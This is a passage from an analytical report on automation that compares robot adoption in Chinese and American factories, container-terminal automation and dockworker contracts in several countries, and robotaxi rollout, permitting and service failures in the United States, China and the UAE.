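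Five years later, ITIF's *Chinese Manufacturers Use 12 Times More Robots Than U.S. Manufacturers* (2023) estimated that in 2021 China had 8 times as many robots as expected given its wages, and the United States had 70% of its expected number. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the 12 in the title. Before any adjustment for wages, China had 1.18 times as many robots per worker as the United States (322 per 10,000 workers, compared with 274). The remaining factor of about 10.2 is the wage adjustment, which amounts to assuming that a robot takes ten times as long to pay off in China.

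ITIF's wage adjustment for 2021 seems to be out of date. Its 2021 figures for China, South Korea and the United States are exactly its 2017 results multiplied by the growth in each country's robot density. ITIF therefore appears to have reused the wages from the 2018 report, though Chinese wages had been rising quickly.

The density of 322 used the old workforce of 37 million. Replacing it, and leaving the wage adjustment alone, gives the following:

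| Year and workforce | Robots per 10,000 workers in China | Same in the United States | China relative to the United States | After ITIF's wage adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, 37 million (ITIF) | 322 | 274 | 1.18 | 12 |
| 2021, 105 million | 114 | 274 | 0.42 | 4.3 |
| 2021, 123 million | 97 | 274 | 0.35 | 3.6 |
| 2024, 122 million (IFR) | 166 | 307 | 0.54 | 5.5 |
| 2024, 105 million | 193 | 307 | 0.63 | 6.4 |

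The correction removes about two thirds of the gap for 2021. The gap has since widened again because China's robot stock grew much faster than America's. Newer wage data would narrow it. If Chinese factory workers cost a fifth as much as American ones instead of a tenth, the ratio for 2024 would be about 3. The gap would disappear only if Chinese labour cost more than half as much as American labour.

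So China probably uses more robots than its wages would predict, though closer to 3–6 times as many than to 12 times. This range relies on ITIF's assumption, for which it gives no evidence, that robot use rises in proportion to wages. If firms buy robots once the payback period falls below some limit, as in the rank models described earlier, robot use could rise much faster or slower than wages. ITIF also assumes that a robot costs the same and replaces the same number of workers in every country.

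In October 2025, ITIF's *I Haven't Worked in Industry, But I'm Right About America's Robot Problem* still described the United States as far behind China in robot adoption and attributed this to official pressure and subsidies. The United States is now far behind only after adjusting for wages, and there are several other possible explanations for the gap.

### Rising wages and fewer young workers

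Chinese manufacturing wages rose by 9.7% a year after inflation between 2005 and 2016, according to Cheng and colleagues. By 2015, an hour of factory work cost about $3.30, more than in Malaysia, Thailand, India, Indonesia or Vietnam. The working-age population grew by 17.7 million in 2003, then more slowly, and began to shrink in 2015. Robot purchases rose rapidly over the same period.

Two trends that move together in one country are weak evidence that one caused the other, since almost everything in China was growing at the time. The number of manufacturing workers also grew, from 62 million in 2005 to 103 million in 2016, because people moved from the countryside to urban factories. Until 2016, Chinese factories faced rising labour costs more than a labour shortage. A shortage is a more plausible cause of robot adoption today, and the IFR expects it to keep driving demand.

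Local governments in China raise minimum wages at different times and by different amounts, which makes it easier to test whether higher wages lead firms to adopt robots. *The cause and consequence of robot adoption in China* (Freeman, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used customs records to see which firms imported robots between 2001 and 2012, when more than 80% of China's robots came from abroad. Firms were more likely to adopt robots where the minimum wage rose. The effect was larger for big firms and for those whose work was routine or needed a lot of labour.

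*Labor costs and the adoption of robots in China* (Fan, Hu and Tang, 2021) compares neighbouring cities on either side of a provincial border, which tend to have similar economies but different minimum wages. The comparison is needed because a fast-growing city may raise its minimum wage and also attract firms that would buy robots anyway. The paper found almost no effect from 2004 to 2007. From 2008 to 2012, a 10% higher minimum wage raised a firm's probability of adopting robots by 0.11 percentage points, which is small in absolute terms, but very few Chinese firms imported robots at all then. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper that compares firms across state borders, found that a 10% higher minimum wage raises robot adoption in American factories by about 8% of its average rate.

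These studies show that higher wages lead Chinese firms to buy robots, but they only cover years up to 2012, and China has bought nearly all of its robots since then. Higher wages can explain why China uses more robots than it used to, but not why it uses more than its wages would predict, since American wages are still much higher.

An earlier version of the first study, Freeman (2020), estimated that one robot in China does the work of about 15 workers, which may help explain why firms there buy robots despite low wages. At 3.30 dollars an hour and 2,000 hours a year, 15 workers cost 99,000 dollars, so ITIF's 250,000-dollar system would pay for itself in about two and a half years. With the 3.6 workers that ITIF assumes, it would take more than ten. The estimate of 15 is an average for firms that chose to import robots early, which probably had the most labour to save. Even so, robots could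 be a good investment at low wages if they replace more workers in China than elsewhere. Firms that used robots also employed more people overall, which is consistent with robots replacing workers on particular tasks while the firms expanded.

### What Chinese firms said

The best information on individual firms comes from the China Employer-Employee Survey, which Cheng and colleagues used to study 1,115 manufacturers in Guangdong, a rich coastal province, and Hubei, an inland one. In 2015, 8.6% of these firms used robots. Only 15% of those, about 14 firms, had received a subsidy for them. The percentage is imprecise because the sample is small, but most of the early adopters evidently paid for their robots without a subsidy.

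Cheng and colleagues then looked for what distinguished firms with robots from other firms of similar size and capital intensity in the same industry and province:

- **Wages:** Firms whose wage per worker was one standard deviation higher were about 3 percentage points more likely to use robots.
- **Staff turnover:** Firms that lost more workers to resignation were more likely to use robots, by 2.7 points per standard deviation. Dismissals had no such link, which suggests that firms were filling gaps rather than clearing out staff.
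- **Type of work:** Robots were more common where workers did manual tasks, but not where they did routine ones.
- **Politics:** Firms run by a member of the Communist Party were 2.4 points more likely to use robots, or 4.8 points after accounting for the other factors. Only the second estimate is statistically significant. State-owned firms were, if anything, less likely to use robots.

Party membership predicted robot purchases but not spending on other machinery. This is the strongest sign in the survey that political priorities affected robot purchases, because the government was promoting robots in particular. The link could also reflect better access to loans or grants. The evidence all comes from a single year, so it doesn't prove a cause.

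Turnover probably affects robot adoption more in China than elsewhere. On average, 31% of a firm's workers left voluntarily in a year, so an employer could reduce its workforce without dismissing anyone. Chinese unions lack independence and play little part in wage bargaining, and firms with a union were no more likely to have robots than firms without one. The holdup problem that may push German or Korean car makers towards robots is therefore unlikely to explain adoption in China.

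### Targets and subsidies

The Chinese government has set targets for robot density since 2013, when the industry ministry aimed for 100 robots per 10,000 workers. The *Made in China 2025* programme raised this to 150 by 2020, and a five-year plan for the robotics industry set a target of 500 by 2025, according to Ma. Whether China met the targets depends on which workers are counted. Under the old count, density was 246 in 2020 and would have been about 550 in 2024, so China met both of the later targets. Under the new count of 105 million workers, density was 90 in 2020 and 193 in 2024, far short of both. Officials set the targets when the old count was in use, so they had in mind far fewer robots than the new count would require.

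Some reported subsidies are implausibly large. ITIF cites plans by Guangdong to spend $135 billion on replacing workers with machines and by Anhui, a poorer province, to spend $86 billion on upgrading its factories. ITIF doubts these figures and mentions a Boston Consulting Group estimate of $6 billion. Even if every one of China's two million robots had been part of a $250,000 system subsidized at 17.5%, the average rate Ma found, the total would be about $90 billion, less than Guangdong alone reportedly planned to spend. The provincial figures must include other kinds of machinery, private investment or money that was never spent.

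Ma, an economist at the London School of Economics, searched a database of Chinese laws and regulations for municipal policies that pay firms to buy or lease robots and found 244 dating from 2014 to 2023. Two cities had such a policy in 2014, and 93, about a third of all cities, had one by 2023. Most of the policies covered 5% to 30% of the cost and were open to firms of any size. About 43% subsidized only locally made robots, and another 28% gave larger subsidies for them.

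To estimate the effect, Ma compared each city that introduced a subsidy with a synthetic control, a weighted average of cities without one. The weights are chosen so that the combined city follows the same trend as the real one before the subsidy starts, and any later difference is then attributed to the subsidy. She found the following effects:

| Outcome | Estimated change after the subsidy |
|---|---|
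| Applications for robotics patents | +13.6% |
| New firms that make robots | +29.5% |
| New manufacturing firms of all kinds | −14.0% |
| Revenue of large industrial firms | +7.8% |
| Employment in large industrial firms | +5.8% |

The study's main gap is that no data exist on the number of robots in each city. Ma reasons that most subsidies favour local robots, so more patents and more local robot makers are a sign that local firms bought more robots. But these subsidies could also lead firms to buy from a local maker instead of one in the next city, which would produce the same result without adding any robots. Richer cities with more large manufacturers were also the first to offer subsidies. Cities that introduced them averaged 483 robotics patent applications, against 67 in the others, so it is hard to find good matches for them. The trends before the subsidy were similar, which helps,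 but a city may have introduced a subsidy because it expected its robot industry to boom.

Even if the subsidies worked, they seem too small to explain why China uses 3 to 6 times as many robots as its wages predict. A 17.5% subsidy shortens payback by 17.5%, which by ITIF's rule would raise robot use by about 21% (1 / 0.825 ≈ 1.21). In Ma's economic model, a 20% subsidy raises demand for robots by 65%. The timing also fits poorly, since robot sales tripled between 2012 and 2015, when only a few cities had subsidies.

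Besides purchase subsidies, ITIF points to tax incentives for equipment and to "administrative guidance", meaning pressure from officials on companies to install robots. Nobody has measured how much this pressure matters. The state also subsidizes robot makers. In 2016, subsidies made up 40% of the net profits of four listed Chinese robot companies, according to Cheng and colleagues. These subsidies can lower robot prices for all buyers, including those who never apply for a grant.

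### Cheaper robots from local makers

Chinese suppliers sold 30% of the robots installed in China in 2020 and 57% in 2024, according to the IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*. Their share fell to 55% in 2025, when foreign suppliers grew faster. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in the Robotics Industry?* quotes an estimate that Chinese robots cost about 30% less than European and Japanese ones. A discount of that size shortens the payback time on the robot itself more than the average subsidy does, but the robot is only part of the cost of a complete system.

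Chinese robot makers have also sold to industries that had bought few robots before. They supplied all 5,700 robots that Chinese textile, leather and clothing factories installed in 2024, which were 95% of the robots installed in these industries worldwide. But these factories employ about 10.8 million people and installed only about 5 new robots per 10,000 workers that year, compared with about 100 in car making. Car makers employ only about 5% of China's manufacturing workers, so the car industry cannot be the main reason for the country's robot use. Large industries with very little automation lower the national average.

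China became the world's largest robot market while it still imported most of its robots, so the market's early growth did not depend on a strong local industry. Foreign makers responded by building factories there. The Swiss-Swedish company ABB and Japan's Fanuc both have large plants in Shanghai, and Yaskawa, also Japanese, has three factories in China. As in Germany and Japan, demand seems to have come before local production. Lower prices may since have contributed to further growth, particularly among smaller firms that could not have afforded a foreign robot.

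## Automated container terminals in five countries

Unlike most factory managers, port operators often need a union's permission to automate, because dockworkers have strong unions and a strike at a port quickly disrupts trade. Container terminals, where cranes move containers between ships, trucks and trains, therefore show how far unions can slow the spread of automation.

At a container terminal, a quay crane lifts an arriving container off the ship, a vehicle carries it to the storage yard, and a stacking crane stores it there until a truck or train collects it. Operators usually automate the stacking cranes first, because the work is repetitive and a yard is easy to fence off. Some also use driverless vehicles between the quay and the yard. Quay cranes are the hardest to automate, and at a few terminals workers steer them from an office using cameras.

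Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025*, from a textbook website by port economists, lists 76 automated terminals worldwide in three groups:

| Type | What works without a driver on board | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automated (50 terminals) | Stacking cranes | 61 hectares |
| Fully automated | Stacking cranes and carriers | 100 hectares |
| Completely automated | Stacking cranes, carriers and quay cranes | 92 hectares |

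The average for all container terminals is 52 hectares. Even the third group still employs people, often to operate cranes remotely.

The equipment is much the same everywhere because containers come in a few standard sizes and the same manufacturers sell to ports around the world. Konecranes, a Finnish company, won a contract in 2018 to supply automated stacking cranes for Khalifa Port in Abu Dhabi, according to MarineLink. According to World Cargo News' *Making the case for AutoStrads*, Kalmar, another Finnish manufacturer, supplied the driverless carriers at the Pier 400 terminal in Los Angeles. Automated terminals multiplied from the early 2010s, when equipment became standardised and cheaper, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Cumulative Number of Automated Terminals and Automated Surface*.

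### When each country started

Rotterdam had an automated terminal in the early 1990s. Germany followed in 2002 with Altenwerder in Hamburg, and Japan in the mid-2000s with Tobishima in Nagoya. The first in the United States, Virginia International Gateway, opened in 2007. Khalifa Port opened in 2012, and China's best-known automated terminals, at Qingdao and at Yangshan in Shanghai, opened in 2017.

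China started late but now has more automated terminals than any other country. Its Ministry of Transport counts 52, according to China Daily (2025), but that figure includes terminals for bulk cargo such as ore, so it can't be compared with the 76 automated container terminals worldwide.

Six of the 84 container terminals in the United States were automated in 2025, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Terminals in the United States*. That is 7%, slightly below the world average of 9%. *The Impact of Automation on the Efficiency of Port Container Terminals* (Tsagkaris and Moschovou, 2025) cites an earlier count of 53 automated terminals worldwide, 11% of them, or about six, in the United States. The two counts may use different definitions, but they suggest that American ports have stopped automating and that almost all the recent growth happened elsewhere.

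### The American review of port automation

*Port Infrastructure* (2024), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, is the most detailed official comparison. It compared the ten largest American container ports with ten large foreign ones: Shanghai, Qingdao, Guangzhou, Dubai, Singapore, Busan, Rotterdam, Antwerp-Bruges, Laem Chabang in Thailand and Tanjung Pelepas in Malaysia. It included no German or Japanese ports.

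| Technology in at least one terminal | American ports | Foreign ports |
|---|---|---|
| Automated gates for trucks | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Automated stacking cranes | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Driverless vehicles that carry containers | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Driverless straddle carriers, which also stack | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Remotely operated quay cranes | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The table somewhat overstates how far American ports lag. GAO chose the foreign ports from the 21 busiest in the world, and those ports handle more cargo than the American ones. A port also counts as having a technology if a single terminal uses it, so large ports with many terminals are more likely to qualify.

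GAO could not find suitable data or enough studies to measure the effects of automation, so it based its findings on interviews with 34 ports, operators, unions and other organisations. A few American ports and operators said that automated cranes and carriers could take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for themselves, by which time the equipment would be near the end of its life. Two operators, one of them foreign, said that their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. Another said that a ten-year rebuild had doubled its terminal's capacity and made it the most productive in the country, although the new machines broke down more often.

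The effects on jobs also varied. The rebuilt terminal needed fewer dockworkers but more skilled technicians, and its total labour costs rose, partly because it handled more cargo. An operator that built an automated terminal on new land said the expansion had created hundreds of jobs. According to SupplyChainBrain, a 2022 study commissioned by the West Coast dockworkers' union found that automation at two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had eliminated nearly 5% of about 13,000 jobs. These accounts can all be true, since a terminal can add jobs as trade grows even while machines replace some workers. The Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud* (2025) notes that changes in trade may outweigh the effect of automation on employment.

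The people GAO interviewed gave three main reasons why American ports automate less:

- **Volume:** One of them estimated that a terminal needs at least 2.5 to 3 million standard 20-foot containers a year for automation to pay off. Most American ports handle less than that in total.
- **Labour agreements:** Some contracts reserve certain tasks for union members or require a minimum number of workers, which reduces the savings.
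- **Type of traffic:** Foreign ports move more containers from one ship to another, and some of those interviewed thought this easier to automate than transfers to trucks and trains.

Sources disagree about whether ship-to-ship traffic favours automation. The International Transport Forum, a transport body linked to the OECD, concluded in *Container Port Automation* (2021) that it does not. According to the summary in HANSA's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021), ship-to-ship traffic fluctuates more, so those terminals need flexible staffing, while ports that serve their own region have steadier traffic that suits machines. But Singapore, which handles mostly ship-to-ship traffic, told GAO that this traffic was a key reason to automate.

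### What the East and Gulf Coast contract forbids

Dockworkers from Maine to Texas work under a single contract between their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), and the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents shipping lines and terminal operators. The current contract followed a three-day strike in autumn 2024 and runs until 30 September 2030. USMX's *Master Contract* bans remotely operated quay cranes, as well as fully automated terminals and fully automated container-handling equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". The previous contract also banned full automation, according to S&P Global (2023).

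Other new technology has to go through a fixed procedure, unless both sides agree that it is minor and costs no work:

1. The operator notifies the union before buying anything and describes the expected effects on safety, productivity and staffing.
2. The operator and the local union have 120 days to agree on staffing and protections.
3. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the remaining points.
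4. If the committee fails too, the dispute goes to an arbitrator within another 30 days. The arbitrator has to decide within 30 days of the end of the hearing, and the decision is binding.

The union can delay semi-automated equipment by about seven months plus the length of the hearing, but cannot block it indefinitely. An operator that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day, and the union may stop work if the operator refuses to acknowledge the violation.

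Fortune (2025) reported that the contract gives ports more room to introduce new technology, provided that they also hire workers. The staffing rules may matter more than the ban. Terminal companies may install new stacking cranes and run them remotely, but they need at least one operator per crane whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. Staffing stays the same for cranes that were already in use.

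In an invented example, a yard runs 20 cranes over two shifts. If one person could supervise five cranes, the yard would need 4 operators per shift instead of 20, saving 32 jobs. An experienced dockworker's basic wage is 54 dollars an hour from October 2026, or about 108,000 dollars for 2,000 hours, so the yard would save about 3.5 million dollars a year. With one operator per crane, it would save nothing on operators during those shifts, and the cranes would have to pay for themselves in other ways, mainly by stacking containers more densely.

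West Coast dockworkers belong to a different union with its own contract, and all three automated terminals there use driverless carriers as well as automated stacking cranes. Of the ten ports GAO reviewed, only Los Angeles and Long Beach have driverless carriers. Federal law is the same on both coasts, which suggests that the contracts matter. But Los Angeles and Long Beach are also the country's two busiest container ports, and a few operators told GAO that they had bought electric driverless vehicles to meet California's emissions targets.

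### How Hamburg's dockworkers bargained

Altenwerder belongs mainly to Hamburger Hafen und Logistik (HHLA), the largest terminal operator in Hamburg. Its engineers designed the terminal to be automated and tested the processes in computer simulations, according to HHLA's *That's how the CTA works*. The dockworkers therefore did not have to negotiate over replacing an existing workforce there. They later negotiated over further automation, such as driverless trolleys on the quay cranes and automated train loading.

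*Automatisierungsschutz im Containerhafen* (Massolle, 2021) describes the agreement that the union ver.di signed with the company in 2014. In it, both sides accept that new technology is necessary and set out what the company must do for its workers in return. Before each project, they score three things: how many employees it affects, how much it changes their work and how much it raises productivity. They multiply the scores, so a project that scores 2, 5 and 4 gets 40. If the result is moderate, the company must study the changes with the works council and offer training where needed. A high result can also lead to measures to protect jobs and health, or to offers of other work.

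The works council believed that blocking automation would cost jobs, because shipping lines could easily move to Rotterdam or Antwerp. American dockworkers on the East Coast have less reason to worry about this because their contract covers every port from Maine to Texas, so a shipping line cannot avoid it by moving to the next port down the coast. This difference in competition probably explains part of the difference in bargaining.

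In February 2025, a month before the American contract was finalised, HHLA and ver.di signed a new agreement that covers automation across the company's Hamburg terminals. According to HANSA's *HHLA gives employees guaranteed employment until 2036*, it rules out compulsory redundancies until 2036 at the company, which has about 6,500 employees. In return, HHLA may move workers between its terminals, since it expects to need fewer at each one. HHLA (2025) says the agreement will speed up its modernisation.

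Massolle's account relies on interviews with employee representatives and comes from a foundation close to the German unions, so it may be too favourable. It also shows that the protections had hardly been tested by 2021, because training had usually been enough. The works council expected automation to eventually leave too little work for everyone, and hoped to share what remained through shorter hours.

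### Are automated terminals more productive?

The International Transport Forum found that automated ports are "generally not more productive than their conventional counterparts". A port's size, location and organisation affect productivity more than automation does. Automation lowers labour costs but raises capital costs, so whether it lowers the total cost of handling a container depends on local wages and on how many workers the machines replace.

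Later studies reached similar conclusions. Tsagkaris and Moschovou scored the efficiency of 20 ports in the Mediterranean region by comparing each port's container traffic and its land, quays and cranes with those of the best performers. They then tested whether a port's level of automation predicted its score. Automation alone did not necessarily raise efficiency, and the number of containers per ship call mattered more. The sample was small, and the researchers had to judge the level of automation themselves. CENIT, a Spanish transport research centre, reviewed academic studies and industry data and concluded that automation had tended to reduce productivity, according to ECTRI's *Automated container terminals promise greater efficiency*.

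Operators tend to automate large terminals with steady traffic, which should be more productive anyway. A simple comparison of automated and conventional terminals should therefore overstate the benefits of automation, yet it shows no clear advantage. However, some operators automate because they are short of land, and a cramped site may slow any equipment down, which could bias the comparison against automation.

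A slower terminal can still be more profitable. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Container Terminal Automation* reports that early adopters had underestimated some benefits, including fewer labour disruptions and shorter waits for trucks. These judgements come from companies that had already invested heavily, but they help explain why operators keep building automated terminals even when the cranes are no faster.

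Waiting therefore looks reasonable for most existing American terminals, since a payback time of 10 to 20 years would put off most buyers even if no union objected. However, this estimate comes from American operators, and staffing rules lengthen the payback time by reducing the savings, so the long payback is partly a result of union contracts and not a fully separate explanation. The same equipment could pay off much sooner where wages are high, traffic is heavy and the rules let one person supervise several cranes.

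A port's age also affects how easily it can automate. Two operators told GAO that automating a terminal on new land is easier than converting a working one, which may have to stop operating during the work. Countries that built new ports after the equipment had become cheaper, as China and the UAE did, could install it with little disruption. An American operator with a working terminal faces a higher cost to install the same machines, even if wages, union and traffic are the same.

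### Ports and factories in the UAE

Labour is cheap in the UAE because most workers come from abroad, many of them from South Asia on low pay. Even so, Tsagkaris and Moschovou list Dubai among the world's leading automated ports, and Abu Dhabi chose automated stacking cranes for Khalifa Port. New sites and heavy traffic explain this automation better than labour costs do.

Factories in the UAE are a different case from its container terminals, and public data on them are sparse. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, in which robots spread when middle-aged workers become scarce, predicts few robots in the UAE because employers there can recruit such workers abroad. The payback formula also predicts few. If each worker costs an employer 8,000 dollars a year including housing, which is an assumed figure, the 200,000-dollar robot from the earlier example saves 6,000 dollars a year after upkeep and takes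 about 33 years to pay for itself.

Even a reliable robot count would be a poor measure of how automated Emirati industry is. Aluminium smelting and petrochemicals are among its largest branches, and their plants run mostly on process control systems, which the International Federation of Robotics does not count as robots. The country could have a very low robot density even if these plants were highly automated and smaller factories relied on manual work.

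## Robotaxis in the United States, China and the UAE

Factories and ports can fence off their automated machines, but a robotaxi drives on public roads among people who haven't agreed to its presence, so its operator usually needs government permission before offering rides. Unlike American dockworkers, taxi drivers rarely have a contract that covers new machines, so those who want to keep driverless cars out have to persuade politicians.

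Robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles on a scale from 0 to 5 from SAE International, an engineering association. At Level 2, which is common in new private cars, the system steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the driver may look away but has to take over when the system alerts them. A Level 4 car does all the driving within a defined area and set of conditions, and if something goes wrong, it has to stop safely without waiting for a human. A Level 5 car could do this anywhere, but nobody has built one.

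People still help Level 4 cars remotely. A car that cannot determine how to proceed can stop and request help from staff in a control centre. Waymo, the American market leader and a sister company of Google, recorded 161,824 such stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is about four for every hundred rides.

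### The steps to a paid driverless ride

Companies open a new city in roughly the same order everywhere:

1. Employees drive the cars through the area to map it.
2. The cars drive themselves, with a safety driver on board who can take over.
3. The cars drive with nobody on board, or with employees as passengers.
4. Invited customers ride, usually for a fare.
5. Anyone can book, and the company adds harder routes such as freeways and airports.

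In Dallas, Waymo began admitting people from a waiting list in February 2026 and opened to everyone in August, after nearly 150,000 people from the list had ridden, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). In San Diego and Tampa, the move from waiting list to open service took six weeks, from 1 September to 14 October. Waymo evidently needs less time in each new city than it used to. Where the law requires permits, a company may need a separate one for each later step.

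### First rides, fleets and current use

| | First paid rides with no staff on board | Latest rides | Latest fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | October 2020, Phoenix (Waymo) | Over 500,000 a week (March 2026); 357,000 a week in California alone (September 2026) | Over 3,600 (Waymo, September 2026) |
| China | August 2022, Wuhan and Chongqing (Baidu) | About 250,000 a week (Baidu, early 2026) | About 1,700 (WeRide, October 2026); hundreds more (Baidu, April 2026) |
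| UAE | November 2025, Abu Dhabi (WeRide); August 2026, Dubai (Baidu) | 7,613 in total in Dubai (by August 2026) | About 600 (WeRide, whole Middle East, October 2026) |

The American figures cover only Waymo, though others, such as Amazon's Zoox, also carry passengers. Waymo does not publish its fleet by city. The total of 3,600 is the sum of Bloomberg's minimum estimates for ten urban areas, which range from over 1,200 cars in San Francisco to over 50 in Houston. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) lists these estimates. WeRide, one of Baidu's Chinese competitors, reported over 2,300 robotaxis worldwide in its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Most of the 1,700 outside the Middle East are in China.

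The date when driverless robotaxi service started in China depends on what counts as driverless. CleanTechnica's *Apollo Go Reaches 20 Million Trips, 190 Million Fully Driverless Kilometers* (2026) gives 20 July 2022 for Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. Those cars, in Beijing, had an empty driver's seat but an employee sitting beside it. Wuhan and Chongqing allowed paid rides with no staff on board a few weeks later.

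In autumn 2025, Apollo Go and Waymo each gave about 250,000 rides a week, according to VCPost's *Baidu Matches Waymo With 250,000 Weekly Robotaxi Rides* (2025). Waymo then doubled its rides in less than half a year. Apollo Go's total stayed almost flat, at 3.4 million rides in the last quarter of 2025 and 3.2 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to traeai, although its best week, in March, exceeded 350,000.

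A system failure then shut down Baidu's service in Wuhan, and Baidu (2026) gave no ride count in its second-quarter results. Distance driven is a rough substitute. Apollo Go's total driverless distance rose from 140 million to 190 million kilometres in the four months to late February 2026, then to just over 240 million by mid-August, so the monthly average fell from roughly 12 million to roughly 9 million kilometres.

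Each robotaxi gives about as many rides a day in China as in the United States. If Waymo had 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles in September, each gave about 24 rides a day. WeRide reports 21 a day for its cars in China. The gap in total rides between Waymo and its Chinese competitors therefore comes mainly from the number of cars in service.

Waymo's cars in California drove about 13 kilometres per ride, compared with 525 for robotaxis in Dubai. Much of the distance in Dubai was testing, so the difference is due more to the service being new than to people disliking it. Even in California, the cars drove 48% of their distance without a rider.

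### How American states give permission

The federal and state governments share the regulation of robotaxis in the United States. The federal road safety agency sets vehicle standards and can require recalls. Carmakers certify their own cars and need an exemption only if a car departs from the standards, for example because it has no steering wheel. The states decide whether a car may drive without a human and whether it may carry paying passengers.

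California has one of the longest approval procedures. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial use. The state's Public Utilities Commission then decides whether the company may charge passengers. Waymo received its driverless testing permit in October 2018. In August 2023, the commission voted three to one to let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected, partly because stalled robotaxis had got in the way of fire engines, but the city had no vote. In August 2026, the commission approved a service area covering 18 counties, according to Hubbard. Waymo had previously reported rides from five counties.

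Most other states where Waymo operates require much less. Waymo carried passengers in 14 cities at the start of September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Ten are in Arizona, Texas, Florida, Georgia and Tennessee, which allow driverless cars and generally keep cities from restricting them. None of the 14 is in the Northeast. New York's governor proposed in January 2026 to allow robotaxis outside New York City, but dropped the plan a month later because the legislature did not support it.

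Labour costs do not easily explain this pattern. Drivers earn more in New York than in Nashville, so a robotaxi that replaces them would save more money in New York. Snow may not be the reason to avoid the Northeast either, since in September Waymo opened in Denver, where it also snows.

Once a state has approved robotaxis, companies can expand quickly. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometres) in five areas within a single week in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It opened in Las Vegas in September. It had also planned to start selling rides in London that month, but London requires approval from three separate bodies, and none had given it by late August (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*).

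### How Chinese cities give permission

City governments issue the permits in China, and a company has to pass several stages of public testing before it may charge fares. Some cities have approved very large service areas. Baidu's in Wuhan covered 3,000 square kilometres, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The Waymo service areas that Herger lists total only about 3,900 square kilometres across the whole United States.

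China's national ministries can overrule its cities and set conditions that affect companies' costs. The Ministry of Transport's December 2023 guidelines require at least one remote supervisor for every three driverless taxis. Like the rule of one operator per crane in American ports, this limits the saving on wages, but companies can still save up to two thirds of what they would pay drivers.

Momenta, which supplies Uber's robotaxis in Munich, faced conflicting city and national policies when it sought a permit for Shenzhen. In April 2026, China stopped issuing new Level 4 permits after Baidu's failure in Wuhan, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Shenzhen wanted more robotaxis and amended its own regulation to lower the barriers for companies and explore opening the entire city. But China resumed issuing permits only after its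 ministries finished a national safety review in late June. Momenta received one of the first, for trials in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Both articles rely on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

### How Dubai and Abu Dhabi give permission

Each emirate has one transport authority that licenses the cars and regulates the taxi trade. In Dubai, this is the Roads and Transport Authority, which agreed with Baidu in March 2025 to bring the company's RT6 robotaxis to the city. Baidu received a permit to test without a safety driver in January 2026 and was selling driverless rides by August, 17 months after the agreement.

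Waymo needed almost five years in California to get from driverless tests to unrestricted paid service, but it was still developing its technology during that time. Baidu arrived in Dubai with a system that had already given millions of driverless rides in China. Any late adopter can save time in this way, so Dubai's 17 months do not prove that its regulator is unusually fast.

Abu Dhabi also has a single authority, but driverless service took much longer to arrive there. WeRide's cars began carrying passengers with safety drivers in late 2021 and without them only in November 2025. Hardly any company could run driverless taxis in 2021, so the technology probably caused more of the delay than the regulator did. More than one company was ready by the time it ended. Gasgoo reported the same November that Baidu and its Emirati partner AutoGo were expanding a fully driverless fleet in Abu Dhabi.

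### What happened when services failed

| Event | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Protests in Wuhan over taxi drivers' jobs, 2024 | New permits across China | Several months, until early 2025 |
| Cruise car drags a pedestrian, San Francisco, October 2023 | All of Cruise's driverless service | Never resumed |
| Power cut in San Francisco, December 2025 | Waymo's service in the city | About a day |
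| Waymo's freeway pause, 2026 | Freeway driving | Over two months, until late July |
| Baidu's system failure, Wuhan, 31 March 2026 | Baidu's service in Wuhan | About four months |
| Same failure | New permits across China | About three months |

On the evening of 31 March 2026, between 80 and 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped on Wuhan's main roads, including its ring roads. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. The cars' emergency buttons did not help. The police said that nobody was hurt and blamed a system fault.

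According to the same article, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, and each stopped where it was, as its safety rules required. Stopping this way is safe for a single car on a quiet street but dangerous when a hundred cars do it at once on busy roads. Neither Baidu nor the government had published details of the cause by late July. A draft national standard, completed in June, requires cars to handle communication failures without relying on remote staff.

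Baidu's cars were back in three districts by 3 August, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The districts are mostly suburban, away from the crowded centre, and FintecDaily reported that some users in one of them waited a long time without getting a car. The four months therefore cover only the time until service partly resumed.

The American case with the worst outcome involved Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her and dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere, and General Motors gave up the business in December 2024.

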